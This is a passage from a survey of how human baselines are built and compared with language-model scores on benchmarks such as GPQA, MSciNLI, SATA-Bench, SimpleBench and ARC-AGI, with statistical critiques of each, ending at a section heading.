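Education, age and political leaning did not significantly predict a person's score. Social perceptiveness, measured by the test with photographs of eyes, and performance on the puzzles did. Whiting told Knowledge at Wharton that each person's idea of common sense "may be uniquely their own".

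The education result is fairly strong evidence that better-educated people do not have more of this kind of common sense. One person's score from 50 claims is uncertain by 5 or 6 points, but this noise averages out over large groups. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between two groups of 1,000 people has a standard error of only about 0.45 points, so even a 2-point advantage would have been easy to detect. The study is much less informative about specialists, because only about 38 participants had a doctorate and it included no group of commonsense researchers or test makers.

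Under this framework, an expert could only be someone unusually good at sharing and predicting other people's views. Some people may well have that skill, since social perceptiveness predicts the score. But a high score on 50 claims wouldn't identify them, because luck alone would produce a few very high scores among 2,046 participants. Researchers would have to give the top scorers new claims and see whether they did well again.

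Even a proven expert of this kind would be an expert on only one population. The majority views here are those of American crowdworkers in 2022, and someone who knows them well could still misjudge the views of pensioners in Naples. Subject specialists and test writers have no particular reason to know either group's views, so using them as a baseline needs a separate justification, such as their familiarity with the labelling rules.

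The title of a radio interview with Whiting, listed in CSSLab's *New insights on common sense take the spotlight on Canadian radio*, calls common sense "not that common, but it is widely distributed". This suggests that a baseline should come from many laypeople rather than a few people chosen for good judgment.

### Language models as survey respondents

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025; final version in PNAS Nexus, February 2026), Nguyen, Watts and Whiting asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 claims. They compared each model with each person on the 50 claims that person had judged, and reported the share of people the model outscored. This replaces a single human baseline with the distribution of human scores.

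Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people. The table compares some models' scores with their accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science and common knowledge that is scored against an answer key.

| | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality | OpenBookQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 88.2 |
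| GPT-4 (April 2024 version) | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 | not reported |
| People | | | 79.4 (median) | 91.7 |
| GPT-5 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 | not reported |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 | 95.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 96.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 74.3 | 71.0 | 72.7 | 22.2 |

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o beat the human baseline on OpenBookQA but outscored only about a third of people on the survey. OLMo-7B scored slightly worse than guessing on OpenBookQA but came within 3 points of GPT-4o on the survey.

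OLMo's survey score suggests that the measure can be fairly easy to do well on. A respondent who said "yes" to everything would get a score equal to the share of claims that most people accept, which is probably well over half, since someone had put every claim forward as true. The commonsensicality formula doesn't correct for this. Reporting the score of an all-"yes" respondent would make both the human and the model scores easier to interpret.

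The stronger models lose more points for disagreeing with people than for misjudging what people think. GPT-5 predicted the majority's view on 79.6% of claims but shared it on only 71.9%. Claude 3 Opus, for example, disagreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would agree. Only 12 of the 21 people who rated that claim agreed with it, so the model's answer is hard to count as an error.

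The measure also slightly favours people, because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the scores with each model's vote included. Most scores rose by 1 to 2 points and the ranking hardly changed. Only one more model, an earlier version of GPT-4, would then exceed the human median of 79.4%.

Small groups of raters affect the scores of both people and models. If 55% of all crowdworkers agree with a claim, a group of 23 will have a majority against it about 31% of the time. Even a respondent who knew exactly what the whole population thought would lose points on some of these claims.

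Nguyen and colleagues also treated each model as a simulated population, so that a 90% probability of answering "yes" stood for 90% of people agreeing. They then compared the claims' scores in the simulated populations with their scores among real people. The best correlation was 0.43, compared with 0.60 between two random halves of the human sample. The real shortfall is larger than the difference between these numbers, because each half has only 11 or 12 ratings per claim and is noisier than the full sample. The standard correction for this noise implies that a perfect simulation could reach a correlation of about 0.87 with the full sample.

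The newest of the 35 models, GPT-5, came out in August 2025, and the researchers told it to answer without explanation or reasoning. Newer models, or GPT-5 if allowed to reason, might score differently.

### Logical-CommonsenseQA: the same questions with two annotators

Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, used the two questions to check the items of a conventional benchmark. They had GPT-4o-mini write three right and four wrong options for each of 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA. A program then joined the options in pairs with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR. For a question about where Sammy might go to be around people, one correct answer is "local events AND social venues" and another is "NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks".

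Two annotators checked the individual options for 250 questions. They saw whether each option was labeled right or wrong, and said whether they agreed with the label and whether most adults would. Junias and Pacheco call a person's own view "awareness" and the guess about others "consensus", the reverse of Whiting and Watts's usage. The annotators' agreement was 0.84 for their own views and 0.91 for their guesses about others, where 1 is perfect agreement.

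The 0.91 is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures only whether two annotators made the same guess, whereas Whiting and Watts could check people's guesses against an actual majority. People's guesses about how many others agree with them are often wrong in the same direction. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a study of what people mean by words for animals and politicians, participants tended to believe that about two-thirds of others would agree with them, whatever the true share. Seeing the intended label probably also made the annotators more likely to accept it.

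After a third reviewer settled the doubtful cases, the official answer was judged correct for 96.4% of the OR items and 89.2% of the AND items, but only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR items. A NEITHER/NOR answer is incorrect if either of its two "wrong" options is acceptable. If these errors were independent, about 14% of the "wrong" options must have been acceptable.

This makes the scores on NEITHER/NOR items hard to compare. People got 7 out of 10 right, which has a Wilson interval of 40% to 89%. Models not trained on the benchmark scored between 13 and 40 without worked examples, so people were probably better than most of them. A small model trained on the benchmark scored 89.5, although only 73.6% of the items have a sound label. If that score is plain accuracy, the model must have given the official answer on at least 60% of the faulty items. As on CommonsenseQA, this suggests that the model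 had learned patterns in how the items were labelled.

### When the majority is wrong

The obvious objection to scoring people by agreement is that the majority can be wrong. *Common sense*, an article on folk knowledge and medicine, reports that some Ao-Naga people of north-east India said insects see at night "because they cannot close their eyes". If most people in a community believed this, an entomologist who correctly disagreed would lose points.

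Surveying more people doesn't necessarily make the majority answer more accurate. *Majority rules*, a paper on how people combine opinions, traces the theorem that explains why voting improves accuracy to Condorcet. The theorem assumes that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. When each person is more likely to be wrong, a larger group makes the majority less reliable. If 23 people judge independently and each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

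People's confidence is not a reliable sign of whether they are right either. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* describes evidence that when people choose between two options, their confidence follows how many people choose the same option, rather than whether it is correct.

Whiting and Watts can reply that they set out to measure which beliefs people share, not which are true. The objection matters little for most of their claims, because raters classed 64% of them as opinions, which nobody can show to be correct or incorrect. On the factual claims, the entomologist could earn full marks for awareness by knowing what the neighbours believe, but would lose points for consensus, and the combined score merges the two. Publishing the two scores separately, and scoring factual claims against the facts as well, would largely answer the objection.

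Another objection is that benchmarks test inference as well as belief. A person who reads the trophy and suitcase sentence has to work out what "it" refers to, whereas a survey respondent only accepts or rejects a finished statement. They do so even when the statement contains some reasoning, such as "My dog is wagging its tail, therefore it is happy". Nguyen and colleagues accept this limit and say their results concern the content of commonsense beliefs rather than the thinking behind them.

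In Junias and Pacheco's tests, LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, correctly judged 79% of single options as plausible or implausible. When the researchers gave it the correct judgments and asked only whether an AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR combination held, it was right 52% to 69% of the time. A survey of beliefs would miss that weakness, so it can't replace tests that ask people and models to work out an answer. It could still improve those tests, because asking a large group of laypeople the same two questions about each gold label would show which labels most people reject.

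## GPQA and MSciNLI: the gap when specialist knowledge matters

It is hard to say who would be an expert in common sense, but chemists clearly know a lot of chemistry that other people don't. Science benchmarks therefore show how large the gap between specialists and laypeople can get when there is expertise to measure.

### GPQA: 65% for specialists, 34% for skilled outsiders

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), from 2023, has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists in each field wrote them and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. Two other specialists and three skilled people from outside the field then answered each question. The outsiders had unrestricted web access and spent over 30 minutes per question on average, partly because right answers earned large bonuses.

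*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to test ways of catching models' errors, reports that specialists, who held doctorates or were studying for one, answered 65% of the questions correctly. Non-specialists got 34% right, when guessing would give 25%.

Some papers report the specialists' accuracy as 74% rather than 65%. GPQA's makers read the specialists' explanations and found that, in a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the question writer, the specialist had described making a mistake. Counting those answers as agreement adds about 9 points. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes the discounted questions as flawed, but the specialists attributed these disagreements to their own mistakes.

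The human baseline is 65%, because a specialist who later admits a mistake still got the question wrong, and outsiders and models don't get the same allowance. The 74% figure, which excuses those mistakes, is more useful as a rough estimate of how many questions have one defensible answer. Up to 26% may therefore be faulty. If specialists did no better than outsiders on those questions, their overall lead of 31 points would become 31 / 0.74, or about 42 points, on the sound ones. Bad gold labels shrink a gap because knowing the subject doesn't help anyone guess them.

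### How the Diamond questions were chosen

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard page, these are questions that the specialists answered correctly and at most one of the three outsiders did. (The makers also let in questions that one specialist got right and the other missed through a clear mistake.)

The Diamond selection rule would produce a huge gap between specialists and outsiders even if all five people guessed on every question. About 5% of the questions would pass by luck, and on those the specialists would have scored 100% and the outsiders 17%. The answers used to select the Diamond questions therefore can't also serve as a baseline for them. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists the specialists' 65% and the outsiders' 34% alongside the Diamond questions, but the 65% comes from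 all the questions collected, before any filtering.

A fair human baseline needs people whose answers were not used to select the questions. In 2024, OpenAI recruited such people, all with doctorates, to answer the Diamond questions for *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. They scored just under 70% and OpenAI's o1 model scored 78%, according to Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*. The original specialists had answered nearly all of these questions correctly, so the selection had inflated their score by about 30 points. OpenAI cautioned that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than someone with a doctorate.

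GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. GPT-6 Astra now leads Artificial Analysis' ranking with 96.3%, more than 25 points above OpenAI's recruits, so the best models almost certainly beat a typical specialist on these questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because the scores have saturated.

Some of the models' remaining errors may be correct answers marked wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* flagged 6 of 165 Diamond questions, on which weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones converged on the same unofficial answer. That is 3.6%, about the share that GPT-6 Astra misses, though these may not be the same questions. The flagged questions could have wrong gold labels or, as their writers intended, very convincing wrong options. Agreement between specialists doesn't settle this, because a specialist can sometimes work out the official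 answer to a faulty question. For example, one physicist could identify the right answer to a GPQA question on quantum computing despite an error in one of its formulas.

### MSciNLI: same training, same pay

GPQA's specialists differed from the outsiders in more than knowledge. They had also written questions for the dataset, so they knew how such questions were written, and they reviewed each question as well as answering it. *MSCINLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024) makes a cleaner comparison of specialists and outsiders.

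MSciNLI consists of pairs of sentences from research papers in computer hardware, networks, software engineering, security and machine learning. The reader decides whether one sentence restates or elaborates the other, gives a reason for it, contrasts with it, or is unrelated to it. In one pair, the first sentence states that uneven data traffic wastes network resources, and the second concludes that understanding the traffic is important. A layperson can see that the first is a reason for the second. Another pair is about "write disturbance" in a type of computer memory and heat spreading from one memory cell to its neighbours. Someone who doesn't know the term has to guess whether the second sentence explains the first or draws a conclusion from it.

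For the human baseline, Sadat and Caragea hired three people with a background in the relevant fields and three with no background in any of them. They hired all six through the same platform, gave them the same training and paid them 60 cents per item. All six labelled the same random sample of the test set, and none had helped to build the benchmark. Sadat and Caragea call the sample small but don't give its size.

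The specialists averaged 89.3 and the laypeople 79.8 on macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the four relations. The gap in accuracy was almost the same (89.1% and 79.5%). Training, pay and choice of items can't explain the gap, because they were the same for everyone. In most other comparisons, at least one of these differed between the groups. For example, SWAG's expert was the paper's first author, and the linguistics students and crowdworkers who took CoLA judged different sentences.

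The design still leaves other explanations open. Researchers can't randomly assign a scientific background, so the specialists may also have been more educated or more used to academic prose. Equal pay per item doesn't give everyone quite the same incentive either, since a layperson who looks up every term earns less per hour. The gold labels may also favour the specialists. Three computer science undergraduates set them by majority vote, and the researchers kept an item only if that vote matched the linking word, such as "However" or "Therefore", that had been deleted from the original text. The test therefore contains the pairs that are clear to people who have studied computer science.

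Each group also had only three people. The laypeople's scores varied much more than the specialists' (standard deviations of 4.4 and 1.2 points), and a Welch test gives a p-value of about 0.06. The 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly zero to 20 points, so a real gap is likely, but its size is uncertain.

Having both scores makes it easier to say precisely what "human-level" means. The best model in the paper, a version of RoBERTa trained on about 229,000 labelled pairs from this benchmark and an earlier one, scored 78.1, just behind the laypeople and 11 points behind the specialists. A model that scored 85 would have beaten the laypeople but not the specialists.

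### SATA-Bench: a lay score of 17.9%

With only a lay score, it is hard to tell what people found difficult. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 questions on topics including news, biomedicine, EU law and toxic language. Each question has up to 15 options, at least two of them correct, and the reader must select all the correct ones. Nine Mechanical Turk crowdworkers answered each question, and the researchers drew one of the nine answers at random as the human answer. These answers matched the full set of gold labels on 17.9% of the questions, compared with 41.8% for the best model, OpenAI's o3.

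The random draw is a lesser problem, because on average it gives the same result as scoring all nine workers individually, and its standard error over 1,604 questions is only about 1 point. But it means the 17.9% isn't comparable with the majority votes used as the human baseline on SWAG or SuperGLUE.

The scoring is much harsher than on an ordinary multiple-choice test, because one wrong tick or one missed option makes the whole answer wrong. If a person judges each of 15 options correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, they get all 15 right only about 21% of the time. The workers' answers were often partly right. About 61% of the options they ticked were correct, and they found 54% of the correct ones.

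Several other choices lowered the human score or favoured the models:

- The researchers kept answers with a single tick, to match models that sometimes return one option. Every such answer is wrong automatically, since every question has at least two right answers.
- Workers earned 84 cents per question and had to spend at least two minutes on it. That is $25 an hour for someone who stops at two minutes and $5 an hour for someone who takes ten.
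- Many of the original labels came from classification systems that workers had no way to learn. For toxic language, the labels came from a program's scores and a cutoff.
- The annotators who checked the gold labels earned at least $35 an hour, were asked to spend five minutes or more per question, and could see four AI models' answers. They were told to try each question themselves first, but the models' answers may still have influenced the labels.

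The researchers raised the score by adding decoy options to catch careless workers and discarding the 7.1% of submissions that ticked a decoy, took under a minute or broke the rules on looking things up.

Nobody tested specialists on these questions, so their score is unknown and the 17.9% could reflect a lack of knowledge, a lack of time or the scoring rule. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how hurried crowdworkers perform under these conditions, but a poor estimate of human ability.

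### Researchers who coach the question writers

Experts can also improve a test without taking it. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to four ways of writing reading comprehension questions. One group only wrote questions, and another also justified each one. Workers in the other two groups took a tutorial and went through three practice rounds, with feedback after each round and only the best advancing. Researchers in language understanding graded the work in one of these groups, and promoted crowdworkers did most of the grading in the other.

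Only crowdworkers answered the finished questions. Ten of them answered each question in a sample from each group. Four of their answers, plus the question writer's own, set the gold label. The majority vote of the other six was the human baseline, so the baseline answers did not influence the gold label.

| Items scored | Writers | Number of items | People | RoBERTa | UnifiedQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
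| Whole sample | No coaching | 482 | 95.9 | 87.2 | 92.5 |
| Whole sample | Coached by researchers | 464 | 92.8 | 80.6 | 89.8 |
| Unanimous items only | No coaching | 340 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 96.2 |
| Unanimous items only | Coached by researchers | 271 | 99.3 | 85.4 | 92.5 |

On the unanimous items, coaching by researchers roughly doubled the human lead, from 7.0 to 13.9 points over RoBERTa and from 2.9 to 6.7 over UnifiedQA, the stronger model. Keeping only unanimous items inflates the human score, as it did on GLUE, but here it inflated the score on both sets of questions. People scored about 99% on each, so the gap widened because the models did worse.

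The result is weaker on the whole sample, where the lead over RoBERTa grew from 8.7 to 12.2 points but the lead over UnifiedQA fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0. The coached writers' questions were harder for people too, and people agreed less about the answers. Nangia and colleagues focus on the high-agreement items because they suspect that many of the rest are ambiguous. That is plausible, but some may simply be difficult, and the filter removes those too.

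Grading by crowdworkers worked less well. On the unanimous items from that group, UnifiedQA trailed people by 1.4 points, a smaller gap than with no coaching. The crowdworkers' grades also agreed with one another much less than the researchers' did (an alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.65). The trial can't separate the effect of the researchers' feedback from the effect of their selection of workers, since only a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the final round.

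This kind of expertise is knowing what makes a good test question, and it doesn't show how well the researchers would have scored. Expert makers can improve a commonsense benchmark even if no one is an expert at answering it. A problem arises only when a maker's own score is used as the "expert" baseline.

### Reading the gap

A wide gap between specialists and laypeople, like GPQA's, suggests that a test needs knowledge most people lack. That is the aim of a science test, but it would be a fault in a commonsense test, probably caused by items that require encyclopedic knowledge, as some in CommonsenseQA do. Before drawing either conclusion, researchers need to rule out that the specialists helped to make the test, that their answers were used to select the items, and that the laypeople were rushed or badly instructed. Training new laypeople in the labelling rules is a good check, because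 if the gap closes, it came from not knowing the rules. On MSciNLI, a gap of about 10 points remained after everyone had the same training.

A narrow gap suggests that the knowledge is widely shared, as it should be for a commonsense benchmark, but it can also mean that the test is so easy that everyone scores near 100%, or so hard that everyone guesses. Faulty gold labels can also hide a real expert advantage, even when specialists write the questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* argues that this share of the expert-written exam's chemistry and biology answers is likely to be wrong. In a later check by the exam's makers, specialists disagreed with about 18%. A small study can also miss a gap. The 5-point difference on CoLA is compatible with no gap and with one of more than 15 points.

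If laypeople outscore experts, the first thing to check is whether the lay answers were pooled, since SWAG's crowdworkers beat its first author only as a panel. If individual laypeople still outscored individual experts on the same items, that would suggest that the gold labels follow an everyday reading while specialists see other possibilities, as Levesque and colleagues feared linguists would with the Winograd sentences. Specialists might also choose "not enough information" more often, because they know what could go wrong with the obvious answer. Laypeople would then be the better human baseline for a commonsense test, but on a science test the same result would be alarming, because the answer key might contain a popular misconception.

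## SimpleBench and ARC-AGI: lay baselines for current models

In 2024 OpenAI's o1 beat people with doctorates on GPQA's Diamond questions. An early version, o1-preview, scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, while nine people with no specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%.

Gaps like this renewed interest in easy questions. Models scored near or above the human baseline on the older commonsense tests, so those tests could no longer show much about what the best models lacked. A model may get a hard chemistry question wrong only because it is missing a fact, but missing knowledge is a much less likely explanation when it fails a question that almost any adult gets right.

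Such gaps still appear, mostly with pictures. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) describes a photograph of a library shelf and a question about whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the spaces between the books, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts. A question about which side of a painting a traveller entered from is less convincing, because the gold label is the bottom edge and the models answered "the lower-left side", which may be nearly the same place.

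This kind of argument depends on the questions being easy for people, so the human baseline matters more than it did on SWAG or GLUE. SimpleBench and the ARC-AGI puzzle series both use lay baselines, but they calculate the human score in very different ways.

### Nine people on SimpleBench

SimpleBench has six options per question. Here is an invented question in the same style: "Omar covers a coin on the kitchen table with an upturned cup. He picks up the cup, carries it to the bedroom and puts it on a shelf. Where is the coin?" The coin is still on the kitchen table, but a careless reader may answer that it is in the bedroom with the cup.

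Tabbit, which makes an AI browser, summarises the benchmark makers' technical report in *SimpleBench* (2026). Nine participants averaged 83.7%, and the best scored 95.4%. All were native English speakers with at least secondary-school mathematics. Each answered 25 random questions, and together they covered all 204. They could use pen and paper, and the makers suggested about three minutes per question. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* lists 213 questions and calls the human baseline provisional.

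The individual score of 95.4% and the average of 83.7% don't quite fit nine people answering 25 questions each. One person's score on 25 questions could be 92% or 96%, but not 95.4%, and the average over all 225 answers could be 83.6% or 84.0%, but not 83.7%. Some people may have answered fewer questions, since 21 correct out of 22 is 95.45%.

The 225 answers are also spread thinly. If they cover 204 questions, at least 183 of the questions have only one human answer, so there is no way to take a majority vote on those or see whether people agree about them. When a participant missed one, a single answer can't show whether the cause was the trap, a lapse of attention or a bad gold label. Outsiders can't check most of the labels either, because only ten questions are public, though this helps keep the others out of models' training data.

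### How uncertain the 83.7% is

If people's true scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points (the value used in earlier examples), the standard error of the nine-person average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{9}\left(0.06^2+\frac{0.837 \times 0.163}{25}\right)} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. With only nine people, the 95% interval is about 2.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, so it runs from roughly 76% to 91%. This covers only the luck of the draw. The participants were volunteers, and people who volunteer for a reasoning test may be better at it than most.

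Models have entered this range quickly. The best score on SimpleBench's leaderboard in November 2025 was 76.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro. These are the top scores from 8 September 2026, with the human figures:

| Who answered | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Best of the nine people | 95.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| Average of the nine people | 83.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% |
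| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |

All five models are inside the interval for the human average. Fable 5.1 scores 2.9 points above that average, which is less than one standard error. With 25 questions per person, detecting a true gap of that size with 80% probability would take about 85 people. The best models therefore appear to do about as well as the participants, but it is too early to say that they do better. According to the introduction on SimpleBench's page, people outperform every tested model, but that comparison is based on Claude Fable's 81.9% as the top score, and two September scores are above the human average.

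If all nine people had a true ability of 83.7%, the best of them would score about 94% on 25 questions by luck alone. The top human score of 95.4% is therefore not evidence that any participant was really better than the models, or that no model has reached human level. If scores on 25 questions vary as assumed above, Fable 5.1 would outscore roughly six people in ten, which is a more useful description than "above average" or "below the best".

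The makers also gave people and models different instructions. They warned people that the questions might contain wordplay and other traps. The standard prompt for models has no such warning, but it does tell them to "always pick the most realistic answer". When the makers tried a more specific prompt on some models, it raised scores slightly. Either hint could raise scores by a point or two, which matters when the gap is under 3 points.

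### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: who solves a puzzle

ARC-AGI tests the ability to pick up a new rule without instruction more than it tests everyday knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are supposed to need no schooling, so laypeople are the natural reference.

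The first version of ARC-AGI has two very different human scores. Two people each attempted the 100 private test puzzles. They got 97 and 98 right, and together they solved all 100. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, put the 98% on its leaderboard. Nobody knows how typical those two people were. *H-ARC* (2024) tested 1,729 crowdworkers online on the public puzzles. They averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the harder evaluation puzzles, even with three attempts at each. Of the 800 public puzzles, 790 were solved by at least one person.

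One careful person scored 34 points higher than the average crowdworker, though on different puzzles. Pay may account for some of the difference. Crowdworkers got $10 for five puzzles, plus a $1 bonus if they solved one picked at random, so trying hard could earn them at most $1 more.

For ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, ARC Prize brought 407 people with varied jobs and experience of puzzles and programming to a conference room in San Diego. Nine or ten people attempted each puzzle, with two tries per person, and a puzzle could enter the benchmark if at least two of them solved it. More than 300 candidate puzzles failed this test. The leaderboard gave the human score as 100% because each puzzle had been solved by at least two people, though this doesn't mean that anyone solved them all.

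The average person did much worse. ARC Prize has reported that 75% of attempts on the final test pairs succeeded, but elsewhere it gives an average of 60%. On the 120 semi-private puzzles, which determine models' leaderboard rankings, an average of just under five of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it, or about half.

In late 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, about level with the average tester but 47 points below the leaderboard's official human score of 100%. A version of Google's Gemini later reached 85%, far above the average tester but still 15 points below the official score.

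The 100% is a pooled score, so it should be compared with a pooled model score. If ten people get two tries each and a puzzle counts as solved once two of them succeed, a model should get ten independent runs under the same rule. A single model run should be compared with the average person. The leaderboard instead compared a single run with a group's pooled score. SWAG had the same mismatch, between a single expert and a vote of five, but here it favours people.

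The rule also lets in some very hard puzzles by chance, depending on who tests them. If only one person in ten can solve a puzzle, there is about a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will solve it. If two in ten can, the chance is 62%.

### ARC-AGI-3: 100% solvable, 42% solved

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human study, in which 458 members of the public came to weekly sessions at a testing centre in San Francisco. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for each game finished. Testers played each game once and didn't know that the study was related to AI. Many were unemployed or under-employed, so they weren't an elite group, but they weren't representative of the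 country either.

ARC Prize revised or dropped games that were too hard and concluded that the benchmark is "100% solvable by humans", but individual testers often failed. In the records it released for 25 public games, testers finished 145 of 342 plays (42%), or 45% if each game counts equally. All ten people who tested one game finished it, but most players failed in 15 of the 25 games, and in one of those only 2 of 14 finished.

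| Version | Testers | People per task | Average person | Solved by at least some people | Official human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 1,729 crowdworkers, online | about 10 | 64% (public evaluation puzzles) | 99%, by at least one | 98% (one person, private puzzles) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 people, in person | 9 to 10 | about 50% (semi-private puzzles) | 100%, by at least two | 100% |
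| ARC-AGI-3 | 458 people, in person | 10 to 54 (public games) | 42% of plays finished | 100%, by at least two | 100% |

For each level, the official ARC-AGI-3 score divides the number of actions a human reference player needed by the number the model needed and squares the result, so a model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1% for that level. The reference was originally the second-best human player on the level. ARC Prize later changed it to the median player, because one lucky early choice could set a target that nobody else could reach.

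Suppose ten people finish a level in 20, 24, 28, 30, 34, 36, 40, 46, 55 and 80 actions, and a model finishes in 35. The model scores (24/35)², or 47%, under the old rule and 100% under the new one. ARC Prize estimates that this change and a second one have a net effect of about half a point for both people and models, but the choice of reference could matter a great deal for a model that plays like an ordinary person.

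Even the median overstates how well the median tester did. Someone who gives up on a level has no action count for it, so the median presumably includes only those who finished. A score of 100% then describes a player who finishes every level of every game at a middling pace, but fewer than half of the plays in the public data reached the end.

At launch in March 2026, the four leading models scored between 0% and 0.3%. On 3 September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%, with the model beating the human reference on 96% of levels. The score can exceed the share of levels beaten because a level can now earn up to 115%, and the surplus can offset shortfalls on other levels. According to OpenAI, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize judged this to be "effectively" human parity.

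"Parity" understates that result. GPT-6 Astra is well ahead of the average tester, who finished fewer than half of the games. It is level with the strictest standard in the table, which credits people with every game that at least two of them finished. The model has therefore caught up whichever baseline is used, whereas for GPT-5.2 on ARC-AGI-2 the answer depended on the baseline. The choice didn't matter in March either, because 0.3% is far below both 42% and 100%. It matters only for scores between the baselines, and models passed through that range in under six months.

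### Attempts, time and money

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of attempts can change a model's score. It contains 544 prompts that people should find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, grouped into families of four. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single prompts right. They scored 100% when one success in each family was enough, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across the family.

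Some of that drop follows from requiring four correct answers in a row. A solver who is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four in a row right 89% of the time. Under the same assumption, a layperson who gets 95% of easy questions right would get four in a row only 81% of the time, so a model at 85.8% isn't necessarily less reliable than a person. Comparing the two would require testing people under the same four-in-a-row rule. SimpleBench instead runs each model five times and averages the scores, which estimates how the model would do if it answered once, as the people did.

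Time is harder to match. The testers on ARC-AGI-2 spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a puzzle, and SimpleBench suggested about three minutes. Neither figure shows how well people can do. ARC Prize paid its ARC-AGI-2 testers $5 per solved puzzle and let them attempt as many as they could in 90 minutes. They could earn the most by skipping puzzles that looked slow, which would lower the average without showing that the skipped puzzles were too hard. On ARC-AGI-3, finishing one more game added only about 4% to a tester's pay, so a bored tester could reasonably have stopped trying. GPQA's outsiders had a better reason to persist because they could earn large bonuses.

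Participants in the ARC-AGI-2 sessions received $115 to $150 for attending and attempted 33 test grids on average, or about $4 per attempt before any bonus. GPT-5.2 cost $1.90 per puzzle and solved about the same share as they did. On ARC-AGI-3, the March models cost $2,200 to $8,900 each and scored almost no points. Reporting cost next to the score would make comparisons clearer, because a model can often gain a few points by reasoning for longer at greater cost, an option that a tester on a flat fee doesn't have.

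### Workers who ask a chatbot

The SimpleBench and ARC-AGI-1 baselines date from 2024. Anyone who repeated the ARC-AGI-1 study with online crowdworkers today would have to worry that some of them would pass the questions to a chatbot. The effect on the baseline depends on how good the chatbot is. If a share $c$ of the answers come from a model with accuracy $a$, and people unaided have accuracy $h$, the measured score is

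$$(1-c)\,h + c\,a$$

If unaided people score 84% on SimpleBench but 30% of the answers come from a chatbot, the measured baseline would be about 71% with o1-preview, which scores 42%, and about 85% with a current model that scores 87%. In the second case, nobody would notice the chatbot answers from the average. On a test where people score 60% and models score 95%, the same 30% would raise the human baseline to about 70% and shrink a model's measured lead over people by about 10 points.

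Attention checks won't catch workers who use chatbots, because a chatbot would pass them too. In the HumanVQA study, Kang and colleagues accepted online participants who failed at most two of eight checks, and 84 of 100 passed all eight, which is good evidence that they were paying attention. Blocking copy and paste, as researchers did with the 424 Prolific workers described earlier, stops workers from pasting questions into a chatbot, but they can still photograph the screen.

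Workers' errors are a more promising sign of copying. Kang and colleagues measure how often a model and a group of people disagree, then compare that with how often they would disagree if the model's errors were random. They use this to find out whose mistakes a model shares, but it could also flag workers who copy from a chatbot. On 240 questions with two options, a worker who is right 80% of the time and a chatbot that is right 90% of the time should disagree about 62 times if their errors are unrelated. Honest workers will disagree with the chatbot somewhat less, because some questions are hard for everyone. A worker who disagrees with it only 20 times has probably been copying. The method needs a good guess about which chatbot the worker used and many questions per person, and SimpleBench's 25 would be far too few.

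The most reliable way to ensure that participants answer for themselves is to watch them take the test. ARC Prize did this at its testing centre, and Kang and colleagues tested 20 of their participants in person with a webcam on them. Supervised sessions cost more, however, which pushes researchers towards smaller samples.

### What the reports leave out

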